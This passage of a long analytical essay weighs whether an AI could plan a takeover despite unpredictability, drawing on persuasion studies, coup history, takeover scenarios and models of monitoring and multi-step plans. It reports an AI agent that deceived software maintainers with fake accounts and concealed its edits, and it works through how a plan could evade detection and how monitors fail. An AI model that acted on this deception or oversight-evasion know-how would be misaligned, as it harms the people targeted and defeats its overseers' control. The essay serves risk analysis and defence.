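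The participants in all the political experiments had agreed to talk, and the researchers had paid most of them. In the 2026 study the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long arguing with a stranger about government policy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI also has to reach its target, which means getting past email filters, identity checks and platforms that remove fake accounts. They add that the people in their experiments were strangers to one another, so an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than a friend or a trusted colleague.

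Outside the laboratory, other people may also argue for the other side. A manager who hears a persuasive case for switching off a safety check can ask her security team, who may have an equally persuasive AI. If both sides argue equally well, their effects may largely cancel out. Suspicion can also make an AI less persuasive. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT did less to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Merely labelling a message as AI-written, however, has not been found to make it less persuasive.

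Most of the effect also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

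In the later study, about a seventh of the effect remained after ten months, which is some evidence that people had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. It also suggests that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If it had kept shrinking by 60 percent a month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the change in opinion or increase it.

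How much this fading matters depends on what the persuader needs. If an AI needs an administrator to approve a request this afternoon, his doubts next spring matter only if he can still reverse the approval. If it needs him to keep a secret for a year, it has to keep persuading him, and each further conversation is one more that he might mention to someone else.

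## Which human decisions would a takeover depend on?

An AI might need one quick approval or a year of secrecy, depending on how it would take power. The second premise of the reply to the chaos argument is that a takeover depends on what particular people do within hours, days or weeks. No AI takeover has happened, so the only evidence for testing this premise comes from written scenarios, the ways people have seized power from one another and, since the summer of 2026, a documented case of AI agents trying to influence strangers without being instructed to.

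### Winning by numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described one of the best-known takeover scenarios in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He first summarised an older argument, associated with Bostrom, in which a superintelligence hacks, manipulates and invents its way to power. He then argued that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. He thought that AIs only about as capable as skilled people working from a computer could still defeat humanity if, for some reason, they all turned against it and there were enough of them.

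To estimate their number, he assumed that training the first such AI would take about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The operations used in training would be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

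People could respond by switching off the servers, so the AIs would need property where nobody could do that. Karnofsky suggested that they might use deception, threats or sincere promises to recruit people who would rent servers and buy land in their own names. The AIs might also threaten a political leader or the head of a company. They might not need an ally at first if they could use a company's servers for something else while making them appear to be doing their normal work.

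Recruiting an ally fits the second premise well. It could take days or weeks, the AI would see how each person responded, and it would matter little which people agreed. An AI that needs any five landlords out of thousands could rely on predictions about groups, though each refusal increases the risk that someone raises the alarm.

The rest of the scenario fits less well. The AIs depend on companies having already installed them throughout the economy, which takes a vast number of decisions over years. Karnofsky expects companies to make these decisions for profit, so no AI has to bring them about. But he also assumes that people will catch some AIs misbehaving and keep using AI anyway. The scenario therefore depends on governments and companies repeatedly deciding not to stop, and an AI would have to judge how they would react to scandals that had not yet happened. Karnofsky's AIs partly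 avoid this problem by behaving well until they see a good opportunity, much as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

### Needing fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about a person or small group using AI to seize power, but the mechanism it describes could also help an AI acting for itself. Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and these people can refuse. If machines do their jobs, they no longer have that chance.

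Automation can make it much less likely that anyone refuses an illegal order, because fewer people have to carry it out. Suppose an order has to pass through 20 people, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If automation reduces the 20 people to 5, that chance rises to about 77 percent, even though the remaining people are no easier to persuade or predict than before.

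Davidson and his co-authors described three ways this could happen. The head of an institution could replace its staff with AIs loyal only to him. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into AI systems that other people come to rely on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

In all three cases, many important human decisions come long before the seizure of power. A defence ministry decides which jobs to give to machines, and engineers decide how thoroughly to check a model for hidden loyalties. The seizure might take only hours, with few people left to influence. An AI with a hidden loyalty could observe a lot while it waited, but it would have to get through every inspection and round of retraining, and being discovered once could end the plan.

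*Mythos and AI enabled coups* makes a similar argument about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. It argues that as such skills spread, fewer people are needed to disrupt important computer systems, and that a small group that does this at the right moment may not need overwhelming force. To seize power, however, a group that shuts down a ministry's computers still has to get the army and the civil service to obey it, unless machines have replaced them too.

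### Why officers join a coup

Military coups are the best-studied cases in which a few people's decisions over a few hours determine who rules a country. In *Seizing power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He rejected the ideas that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

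Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing, and so acts on beliefs about what they will do. An officer who joins a failed coup or resists a successful one may face a firing squad, and few officers want a civil war. The safest choice is to join whichever side most other officers choose.

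Singh's closest evidence comes from seven coup attempts in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, reports that most of the officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side they thought would win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, which he thought was because they are better able to convince others that the outcome is settled.

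His other detailed case is the failed coup in Moscow in 1991. The plotters had much more force than their opponents, the supporters of Russian president Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's side spread the message that large numbers of soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey an order to attack the parliament building, and called off the attack.

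Coup plotters can help themselves succeed by announcing that they have already won. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters usually make this claim before it is true. If commanders believe it, they support the new rulers and suppress opposition, which makes it true. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. A recommender's prediction can make a video popular in the same way.

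### Why the result is hard to foresee

A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows why outcomes that depend on expectations are so hard to predict. In a coup, for example, each of 100 officers might join once a certain number of others have. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first officer joins, which brings in the second, then the third, and eventually all 100.

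Now suppose that the second officer is slightly more cautious and needs two others to join first instead of one. The first officer joins and nobody follows. The two armies are almost identical, and nobody could tell them apart with an opinion poll, but the coup succeeds only in the first.

In the same model, a plotter could steer an outcome that she could not predict. Suppose she broadcasts that 50 officers have joined, and everyone believes her. In either army, 51 officers need at most 50 others to have joined before they do, so all 51 join. That is enough for the next officer to join, and the rest follow. The plotter does not need to know which army she faces. But if the government simultaneously broadcasts that nobody has joined, the outcome depends on whom each officer believes.

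Even people who are present find it hard to tell how a coup will end. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that communication among the security forces matters so much because of this uncertainty, since choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Good data about the wrong people can also mislead outsiders. Good Authority's reviewer once judged a coup in Lesotho unlikely because polls showed that most citizens rejected military rule. She later wrote that she had been "totally wrong" to draw that conclusion.

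About half of all coup attempts succeed. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) attributes this to plotters waiting until their chances justify the risk of execution. On this account, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. If that is right, the figure can't be applied to an AI, which might accept much worse odds if it expected its developers to replace it soon.

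In Capozza's model, influence over a coup comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra numbers add nothing. The hundreds of millions of AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would therefore not help in a coup unless some of them held positions with that kind of influence. They could still matter in the longer economic and military contest that Karnofsky had in mind.

### Objections to Singh

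Orbach accepts that expectations matter but thinks Singh gives too little weight to what officers believe in. Seven of the eight attempts Singh examined closely were in one country, and his data begin in 1950, which leaves out important earlier cases. In July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was behind them, and some believed it for an afternoon. Once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, even supporters began to desert the plotters, because both sides had assumed that soldiers would never follow them while he lived.

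In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers seized much of the city centre, and some undecided colleagues seemed ready to join them. The emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down, and it collapsed within days. A forecaster who knew how officers regarded the emperor would have known that his order could end the revolt, but would still have had to predict that he would intervene, even though he usually stayed out of politics.

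In 2016, coup plotters in Turkey seized a television station and broadcast their claim to power, much as plotters should under Singh's theory. President Erdoğan reached the public on another channel through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed. Singh told On the Media that the plotters erred by having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. When a general shows his face, people infer that he expects to win, because he probably wouldn't take that risk otherwise.

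An AI cannot risk its life in a comparable way. It might forge a video of a general, but the video would be much less convincing once the real general appeared on another channel. It could also work through a person willing to take the risk. Either way, the officers would have to expect one another to obey the new ruler, and they are much more used to obeying generals than machines.

Coups nevertheless support the second premise better than any of the AI scenarios do. Their outcome depends mostly on a limited number of officers who decide within hours or days, and plotters can watch who declares for which side and change their message. The third premise is harder to support, because the officers' choices depend on one another and are therefore hard to predict.

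### Cortés and Pizarro

Coup plotters know their own society well. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, looked for precedents among outsiders. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532.

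Kokotajlo argued that these men had only a tiny share of the world's resources and that their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not vastly better. They also arrived knowing very little about the societies they invaded. He concluded that an AI might be able to take over without being overwhelmingly superior. Their ignorance is the most interesting part for the dispute about prediction, because neither man could have planned his conquest in advance, and both learned from interpreters and captives as they went.

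In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall disputes the traditional story that a handful of exceptional men won the conquest. That story comes largely from reports the conquistadors wrote to win rewards from the Spanish crown. Indigenous allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards in the fighting, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before the final siege. The Inca empire had just been through a civil war, and an independent Inca state survived until 1572, so the conquest was not complete after a few days. Historians disagree on some points. Camilla Townsend, for example, gives Spanish technology more weight than many of her colleagues do.

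Kokotajlo anticipated the objection about disease. His third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean without a comparable epidemic. But Albuquerque held ports that he could supply and defend by sea, which is a much smaller achievement than ruling an empire.

The objection about allies is harder to answer. The leaders of Tlaxcala, a state at war with the Aztecs, fought Cortés for a few weeks in 1519 and then joined him. That decision was short-range and may have determined the outcome, as the second premise would suggest. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to want the Aztecs defeated, so the alliance is weak evidence that Cortés steered them. An AI might benefit in the same way from a government or company that believed it was using the AI against a rival. The AI would then depend on finding people whose existing conflicts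 suited its plans.

Choosing examples once the outcome is known also makes such conquests look easier than they were. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida, and only four of them are known to have survived. The successful expeditions alone show that a small group of outsiders can win, but not how often.

### The maintainer who refused

The clearest evidence that AI agents will try to influence people unprompted comes from a routine hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in the test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real targets on the live internet. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6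 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions: 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none by the other five models.

The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* describes the worst incident, which lasted 34.5 hours. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, where maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers and created several false identities. When someone publicly questioned the proposed change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It used one false account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and another to thank the first for its independent review. It also wrote in Danish to a Danish-speaking maintainer. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

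The agent was trying to solve the exercise it had been given, not to take over anything, and AISI said nobody had told it to deceive. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs a configuration error led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, though agents sometimes behaved this way when the exercise was set up correctly. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) adds that AISI was still unsure when the agent realised it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

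Even so, the incident matches the second premise closely. The agent needed one person's approval, pursued it for about a day and a half, and changed its approach when it met resistance. It chose to influence a person because this seemed a useful way to complete a technical task, so agents may try such things without any ambition to seize power.

The refusal is very weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. Even an approach that worked 95 percent of the time would meet a refusal one time in 20, so by the usual statistical standard, one refusal rules out only success rates above 95 percent. To show that the rate was below 5 percent, researchers would need 59 refusals in a row from people who decided independently. Outside a test, they would also hear more about attempts that someone caught than about those that nobody noticed.

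The refusal shows that a person can resist a persistent and fairly elaborate deception when he has something to check. The maintainer could read the code, which friendly reviews could not change. An official deciding whether an urgent message really comes from her superior may have much less to check, unless she can telephone him. An overworked maintainer who skims each change might also be easier to deceive.

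An attempt can also continue after one refusal. The agent considered returning under a new identity. In a separate part of the tests, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. A maintainer who refuses one agent may therefore have to refuse later agents, which can learn from the first attempt. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

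### Plans that depend on machines and matter

Some routes to power do not require anyone's agreement. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. An agent that tries to break into a computer usually learns quickly whether an attempt has worked, so it needs only short-range predictions. But those predictions are mainly about how software will respond, so evidence about predicting people has little bearing on them.

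In other scenarios, people make the decisions slowly and nobody has to steer them. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a world in which organisations gradually hand more decisions to AIs that pursue measurable goals, such as profit or reported satisfaction, until people can no longer change course. Millions of managers make these choices over many years, each for ordinary reasons. The second premise is false of this scenario, but the chaos argument does not rule the scenario out either, because no AI has to foresee the outcome.

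The premise is least useful for plans that rely on new technology. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a scenario in which an AI designs microscopic machines and gets people to make the first parts without knowing what they are for. The human decision is small and quick, and an AI might well obtain it by placing an order that looks normal. The rest of the plan depends on whether the machines work. The AI would have to predict how matter would behave in untested conditions, accurately enough for a long series of steps to succeed.

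Chaos does not stop engineers from predicting how bridges and engines will behave for decades, because they design them so that small errors stay small. But even aircraft makers, who simulate their designs in great detail, test each new model in the air before it carries passengers, since a simulation can leave out something that matters. An AI could also run experiments and correct its design after each one, but it would need laboratories, materials and time, and the experiments might attract attention.

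The same difficulty arises in Karnofsky's scenario once the AIs have allies and property, because they still have to build factories, robots and weapons. Predicting what a landlord will do next week can get them a building, but they can't learn from it whether a new weapon will work or how long a factory will take to produce enough of them.

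## Can short steps add up to a takeover if the long range is unpredictable?

Factories and weapons take a long time to build, and a takeover might need other things that take as long. Barak and Edelman listed some in a footnote: setting up many companies to earn large sums, running successful political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories without anyone noticing. An AI might predict each sale, bribe and speech well enough a few days ahead, but it would still have to choose the ones that lead to power. This objection is harder to answer than the one about chaos in the brain, because it applies even if people are predictable over a week.

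### Barak and Edelman's long-horizon argument

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it needs planning over long periods and across many people, on the scale of a world takeover. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing a company's strategy for the next ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

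They expect intelligence to help less the further ahead one forecasts. A sophisticated forecaster beats a simple rule by a wide margin at short range, but neither beats the baseline beyond the forecast horizon. Using the baseline takes only modest skill, so at that range a superintelligence and a competent manager would make equally good forecasts.

To show what this means for power, Barak and Edelman imagined two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. In the first firm, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human can soon check whether the share has grown. In the second, the AI chief executive might follow a strategy too intricate to explain, with no measurable progress along the way, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen after analyzing millions of possible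 continuations. Barak and Edelman doubted that such strategies work in a world with so much randomness, or that a sensible board would trust one.

They therefore expect a hostile AI to face people who use short-term AI for engineering, analysis and security. The hostile AI's only distinctive skill would be long-term strategy, where they think extra intelligence helps least. They accept for the sake of argument that someone may build an AI that plans over years, but think it would have no insurmountable advantage over people assisted by short-term AI.

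Their essay also gives a reason long-term planning is hard to teach. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and rewards strengthen the actions that led to them. If the reward comes only at the end and every step might lead to a dead end, the share of attempts that earn it shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10 percent chance of a dead end at each step, 35 percent of ten-step attempts reach the reward, but only about one in 38,000 hundred-step attempts does. Developers have since been able to train AI agents this way on tasks that take people hours, because the agents start from language models that already avoid most dead ends. A takeover would be harder to learn, since an AI can't restart the world from an earlier position as it can a game of chess.

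### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from Sweden, where nearly all men used to take tests for military service at about 18. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores to the men's later occupations. The scores run from 1 to 9, with the middle fifth of men at 5, and each point is half a standard deviation. Barak and Edelman quoted the cognitive scores but not the leadership scores reported beside them.

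| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Barak and Edelman reasoned that if quick processing of information were the key to running a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent in cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above the average. The chief executives of larger firms averaged only 0.85 standard deviations above it. Barak and Edelman thought it implausible that companies were making a mistake by not hiring cleverer people, given how much they pay.

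The leadership scores may offer another explanation. Psychologists interviewed the men who had scored at least 5 on the cognitive test and rated them on qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability. Chief executives of the larger firms scored higher on this measure than any other group in the table. AI Impacts had already suggested that a trade-off between intelligence and some other useful quality, such as charisma, would explain the Swedish data.

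Even without a trade-off between qualities, selecting for several lowers the average on each. Suppose a company hires from the top 0.1 percent of candidates. If it judges them on intelligence alone, its hires will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. If it gives equal weight to intelligence and three unrelated qualities, its hires will average only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on each. A more intelligent candidate will still have a better chance than an otherwise identical one.

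Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied similar Swedish data on 1.3 million men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, but in the top 5 percent for a combination of cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. Among chief executives, pay and company size rose almost linearly with these traits.

However, the traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large companies receive, and even less of the differences in how companies performed. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 managers who had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive in that group but never held such a job during the seven years studied. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that leadership takes much more than what an intelligence test measures. But it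 is only weak evidence that intelligence stops helping, and it doesn't show how a mind far outside the human range would perform. In the discussion of the essay, Barak accepted that he could not rule out a sudden improvement far above human ability, but saw no evidence for one.

### How much does a small advantage matter?

AI Impacts thought Barak and Edelman had found something interesting but had misdescribed it. Working out the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult, so doing as well as possible does not necessarily take less skill. Each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit, but Barak and Edelman's essay does not show that this benefit is close to zero.

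A small advantage can also decide a conflict. One commenter gave the example of an army that can predict the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. Something like this happened in June 1944, when Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel and General Eisenhower used it to land troops in Normandy. German forecasters had fewer observations from the Atlantic and expected the bad weather to continue. Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the defense of the coast, had gone home to Germany. Neither side could have forecast the weather on the day of the landings a month earlier.

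The AI researcher Kaj Sotala argued in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that the existence of limits to prediction does not show that humans are near them. One of his examples was superforecasters. If some people can forecast three times as far ahead as others, the others were not at the limit.

Sotala also reviewed research showing that people become experts when they repeatedly face the same kind of task and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Intelligence analysts tend to do badly because each case is different and they may never find out whether their judgment was correct. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that long-term political forecasting offers almost nothing to learn from. They thought poker and warfare were different because the best moves reliably improve the odds,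 even though the result is uncertain.

In a takeover, as in warfare, some moves would be better than others even if nobody could foresee the outcome. But an AI would have had no practice at takeovers, and might not learn for months whether an early move had helped. Sotala's argument is therefore compatible with an AI planning better than people over years, but does not show how the AI would acquire that skill.

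Another commenter thought the AI would not need an advantage in long-term planning, because it would choose simple, short plans that use the advantages it does have, such as hacking into as many computers as possible and running its own software on them. *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Knight Lee, 2024) considers an AI with a similar imbalance of skills. But even a simple plan of this kind has several steps, and its chance of success depends on how the risks at each step combine.

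### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and all ten must succeed. The chance that the plan works is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

Now suppose the AI can retry any failed step once without penalty. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1 percent of the time, so the plan works about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰).

Second attempts are rarely free, because a failure may attract attention. If each first failure has an even chance of exposing the plan and ending it, the chance of getting through one step is

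0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945,

and the chance of getting through all ten is about 57 percent.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempts | 35% | 0.5% |
| One free second attempt at each step | 90% | 61% |
| One second attempt, unless the first failure exposes the plan | 57% | 6% |

In the last case, exposure causes about ten in every eleven failures of the ten-step plan. The AI would therefore gain more from reducing the risk of exposure than from making more attempts. Halving that risk would raise its chance of success from 57 to 72 percent, while unlimited further attempts with the same risk would raise it only to 58 percent.

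The 90 percent figure is invented, and nobody knows how many steps a takeover would require. But the calculation shows that the length of a plan matters less than the number of steps at which a mistake can't be corrected. A five-year plan can be more likely to succeed than a one-week plan if its errors are easier to correct.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model for ordinary work by AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured the length of a task by the time a person would need for it, and suggested that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of that time. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it completes half of all tasks of length h, its chance of completing one of length t is

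success = 2^(−t/h).

If each step is equally likely to fail and any failure ends the task, the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are only about a third as long as those it completes half the time. An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of steps completes tasks of about 6.6 steps half the time.

### When the steps depend on one another

Both calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step doesn't change the chances at the next. The calculation with second attempts also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Several things could make these assumptions false.

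Some plans are easier than others at every step. Suppose that each step has a 99 percent chance of success in half of all plans and an 81 percent chance in the other half. The average is 90 percent, but a ten-step plan succeeds about 51 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent if every step of every plan had a 90 percent chance. Among the plans that get through five steps, about 94 percent also succeed at the sixth, because most of the hard plans have already failed.

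Later analyses found that an AI agent's risk of failure seemed to fall as a task went on, and in 2026 Ord withdrew his suggestion that it was constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that results pooled from different tasks can't show whether the risk falls during each task or only appears to fall because easy tasks last longer. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two. Similarly, an AI that has completed five steps of a plan may have become less likely to fail, or its plan may have been easy from the start.

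The risk of failure can also rise as a plan goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to fail as they made more decisions in a series, and that success could collapse within as few as 16 self-directed steps. A plan based on deception could have the same problem, since every new lie has to fit all the earlier ones.

A second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. If a guard refuses to open a door because he has recognised a trick, a better-worded request is unlikely to help. If second attempts work only half the time, the 90 percent in the table falls to 60 percent, and the 57 percent falls to 46 percent.

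An AI could also pursue several plans at once. If it tried five independent ten-step plans, each with a 35 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88 percent of the time. But people who uncovered one plan would look for others, and might switch off the AI behind all five. Commenters on a related post were also unsure that early agents would manage so many plans well, since language-model agents have been particularly bad at recovering from setbacks.

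### Do gains accumulate?

Success can also change the AI's odds by leaving it with something that makes the next step easier. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, used a similar idea to argue that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In the systems the theory usually describes, every quantity stays within a fixed range, and far enough ahead only the long-run odds can be predicted. Economic output and technology have instead kept growing for a long time. Kosoy thought this left an AI plenty of room to plan further ahead than people can.

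Barak replied that one can divide the future into a trend that a fairly simple rule can predict and chaotic fluctuations that are just noise over a long period. Complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so he expected the simple rule to account for most of what can be predicted. Kosoy answered that the world contains processes at many speeds, each of which influences slower ones, so a planner could start with the slow processes and work back to what it has to do now.

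Barak's answer is stronger as a claim about forecasting than about power. Anyone can predict that invested money tends to grow, but its owner gets the benefit. An AI could get far ahead without special long-range foresight if it won slightly more often than it lost and kept what it won.

A gambling problem shows how much this can matter. A gambler starts with 10 chips and bets one at a time at even odds. If she wins each bet with probability p and loses with probability q, her chance of reaching 100 chips before she runs out is

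[1 − (q/p)¹⁰] / [1 − (q/p)¹⁰⁰].

If she wins 55 percent of her bets, the chance is about 87 percent, even though she never predicts beyond the next bet. If she wins half of them, the formula no longer applies and the chance is 10 percent. If she wins 45 percent, it is about one in 80 million. The stakes also have to be small. If she wins 55 percent of her bets but stakes everything each time, she has to win four times in a row, which happens about 9 percent of the time.

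But small steps take longer, which gives other people more time to notice. When the gambler with a 55 percent chance of winning each bet reaches 100 chips, it takes her nearly 900 bets on average. If each bet also carries a one in 1,000 chance that the casino throws her out and confiscates her chips, her chance of reaching 100 falls from 87 to 38 percent. An AI would also have to choose between a few large gambles and a long period of hiding.

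Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappears within months, so changed beliefs are a poor thing for an AI to accumulate. Money, passwords and official positions last until someone takes them away, and each can help with the next step. An AI could use money to buy more computers or a password to find out who approves payments, and an official can appoint other officials.

Joseph Stalin's rise is a well-known human example. In 1922 he became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, a post that many of his colleagues regarded as administrative. It helped him put supporters into party jobs, and by the end of 1929 he had defeated his main rivals one after another, although they were also trying to build support. Historians disagree about how much he planned in advance and how much he owed to his control of appointments. But a politician who can appoint the people who will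 vote next month does not need to foresee the next seven years.

An AI's gains would accumulate only if it made them faster than people reversed them. Suppose it uses stolen accounts to break into others, adding 10 percent to its total each week. If a security team then finds and closes 5 percent of the total each week, the number grows by a weekly factor of 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, and doubles in about 16 weeks. If the team closes 10 percent, the factor is 0.99 and the number slowly shrinks. Some gains are much harder to reverse than others. A bank can freeze an account within minutes, but if an AI has copied itself to unknown computers, nobody can be sure of having found every copy.

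### What defenders can do

Barak and Edelman observed that research on losing control of AI has concentrated on giving AI systems the right goals. People also protect themselves from criminals and hostile states by locking doors and threatening punishment. The simplest safeguard of this kind against an AI that relies on one person's help is to require approval from more than one person. If each official wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous requests, three who judge independently will all approve only one in 1,000. But if the second and third trust the first signature and each approve 80 percent of the dangerous requests that reach them, about 6 percent get through.

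Random checks are more likely to catch a plan the more forbidden actions it requires. If inspectors choose 2 percent of an AI's actions at random and examine them thoroughly enough to recognise any forbidden one, a plan with 10 forbidden actions escapes notice about 82 percent of the time, and a plan with 100 only about 13 percent. Because the choice is random, the AI gains nothing by studying the inspectors' habits, just as a player of matching pennies gains nothing by studying an opponent who chooses at random.

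Defenders can also change their routines, so that what an AI has learned about an organisation goes out of date. But odd requests are harder to notice when procedures keep changing. If the rules for approving payments change every week, employees may see nothing strange in one more unfamiliar form.

Cutting off contact stops an AI from correcting its errors or renewing its influence. A company can partly cut off contact by replacing passwords regularly and limiting what the AI remembers from one task to the next. These measures can't undo payments the AI has already made or remove people it has already recruited. A company that relies on AI for its daily business may also hesitate to switch it off on suspicion alone.

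Barak and Edelman emphasised AI itself as a defence. They suggested that short-term systems could monitor other AIs and help programmers write software that is mathematically proven to be secure. Kosoy replied that such a proof holds only if its assumptions do, and an attacker might exploit a hardware fault that the proof ignores. She also thought people would struggle to tell a short-term AI exactly what to prevent. Barak answered that defenders don't need perfect proofs. Attackers and defenders already compete to find unknown flaws in software, and AI would help both sides without necessarily favouring the attackers.

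If a monitor has a 20 percent chance of detecting each step of a ten-step plan, the whole plan goes undetected only about 11 percent of the time. This again assumes that the chances of detecting each step are independent. But a monitor that misses the first step because it doesn't recognise a certain kind of deception will probably miss the later steps too, and so will a second copy of the same monitor.

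The monitors also have to be on the defenders' side. Barak and Edelman acknowledged that training for short-term goals could accidentally produce an AI with long-term ones, though they thought preventing this would be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals. One commenter described how it might happen. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training, so that its developers don't change the goal. The developers would see the same good results as from an AI that cared only about the task.

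People who keep control of their AI systems may find it easier to win allies. Barak thought most people would keep an AI out of positions of power unless it was far better than a human leader, because they would suspect it did not share their interests. Kosoy pointed out that an AI could pretend to be human, or work through a person willing to act as its front for money or status.

Most of these defences are expensive or inconvenient, so how widely people use them may depend on whether they have seen a takeover attempt fail. A reader of Knight Lee's post thought a failed attempt by an early AI might alert people in time to prevent a second one, but considered this moderately unlikely.
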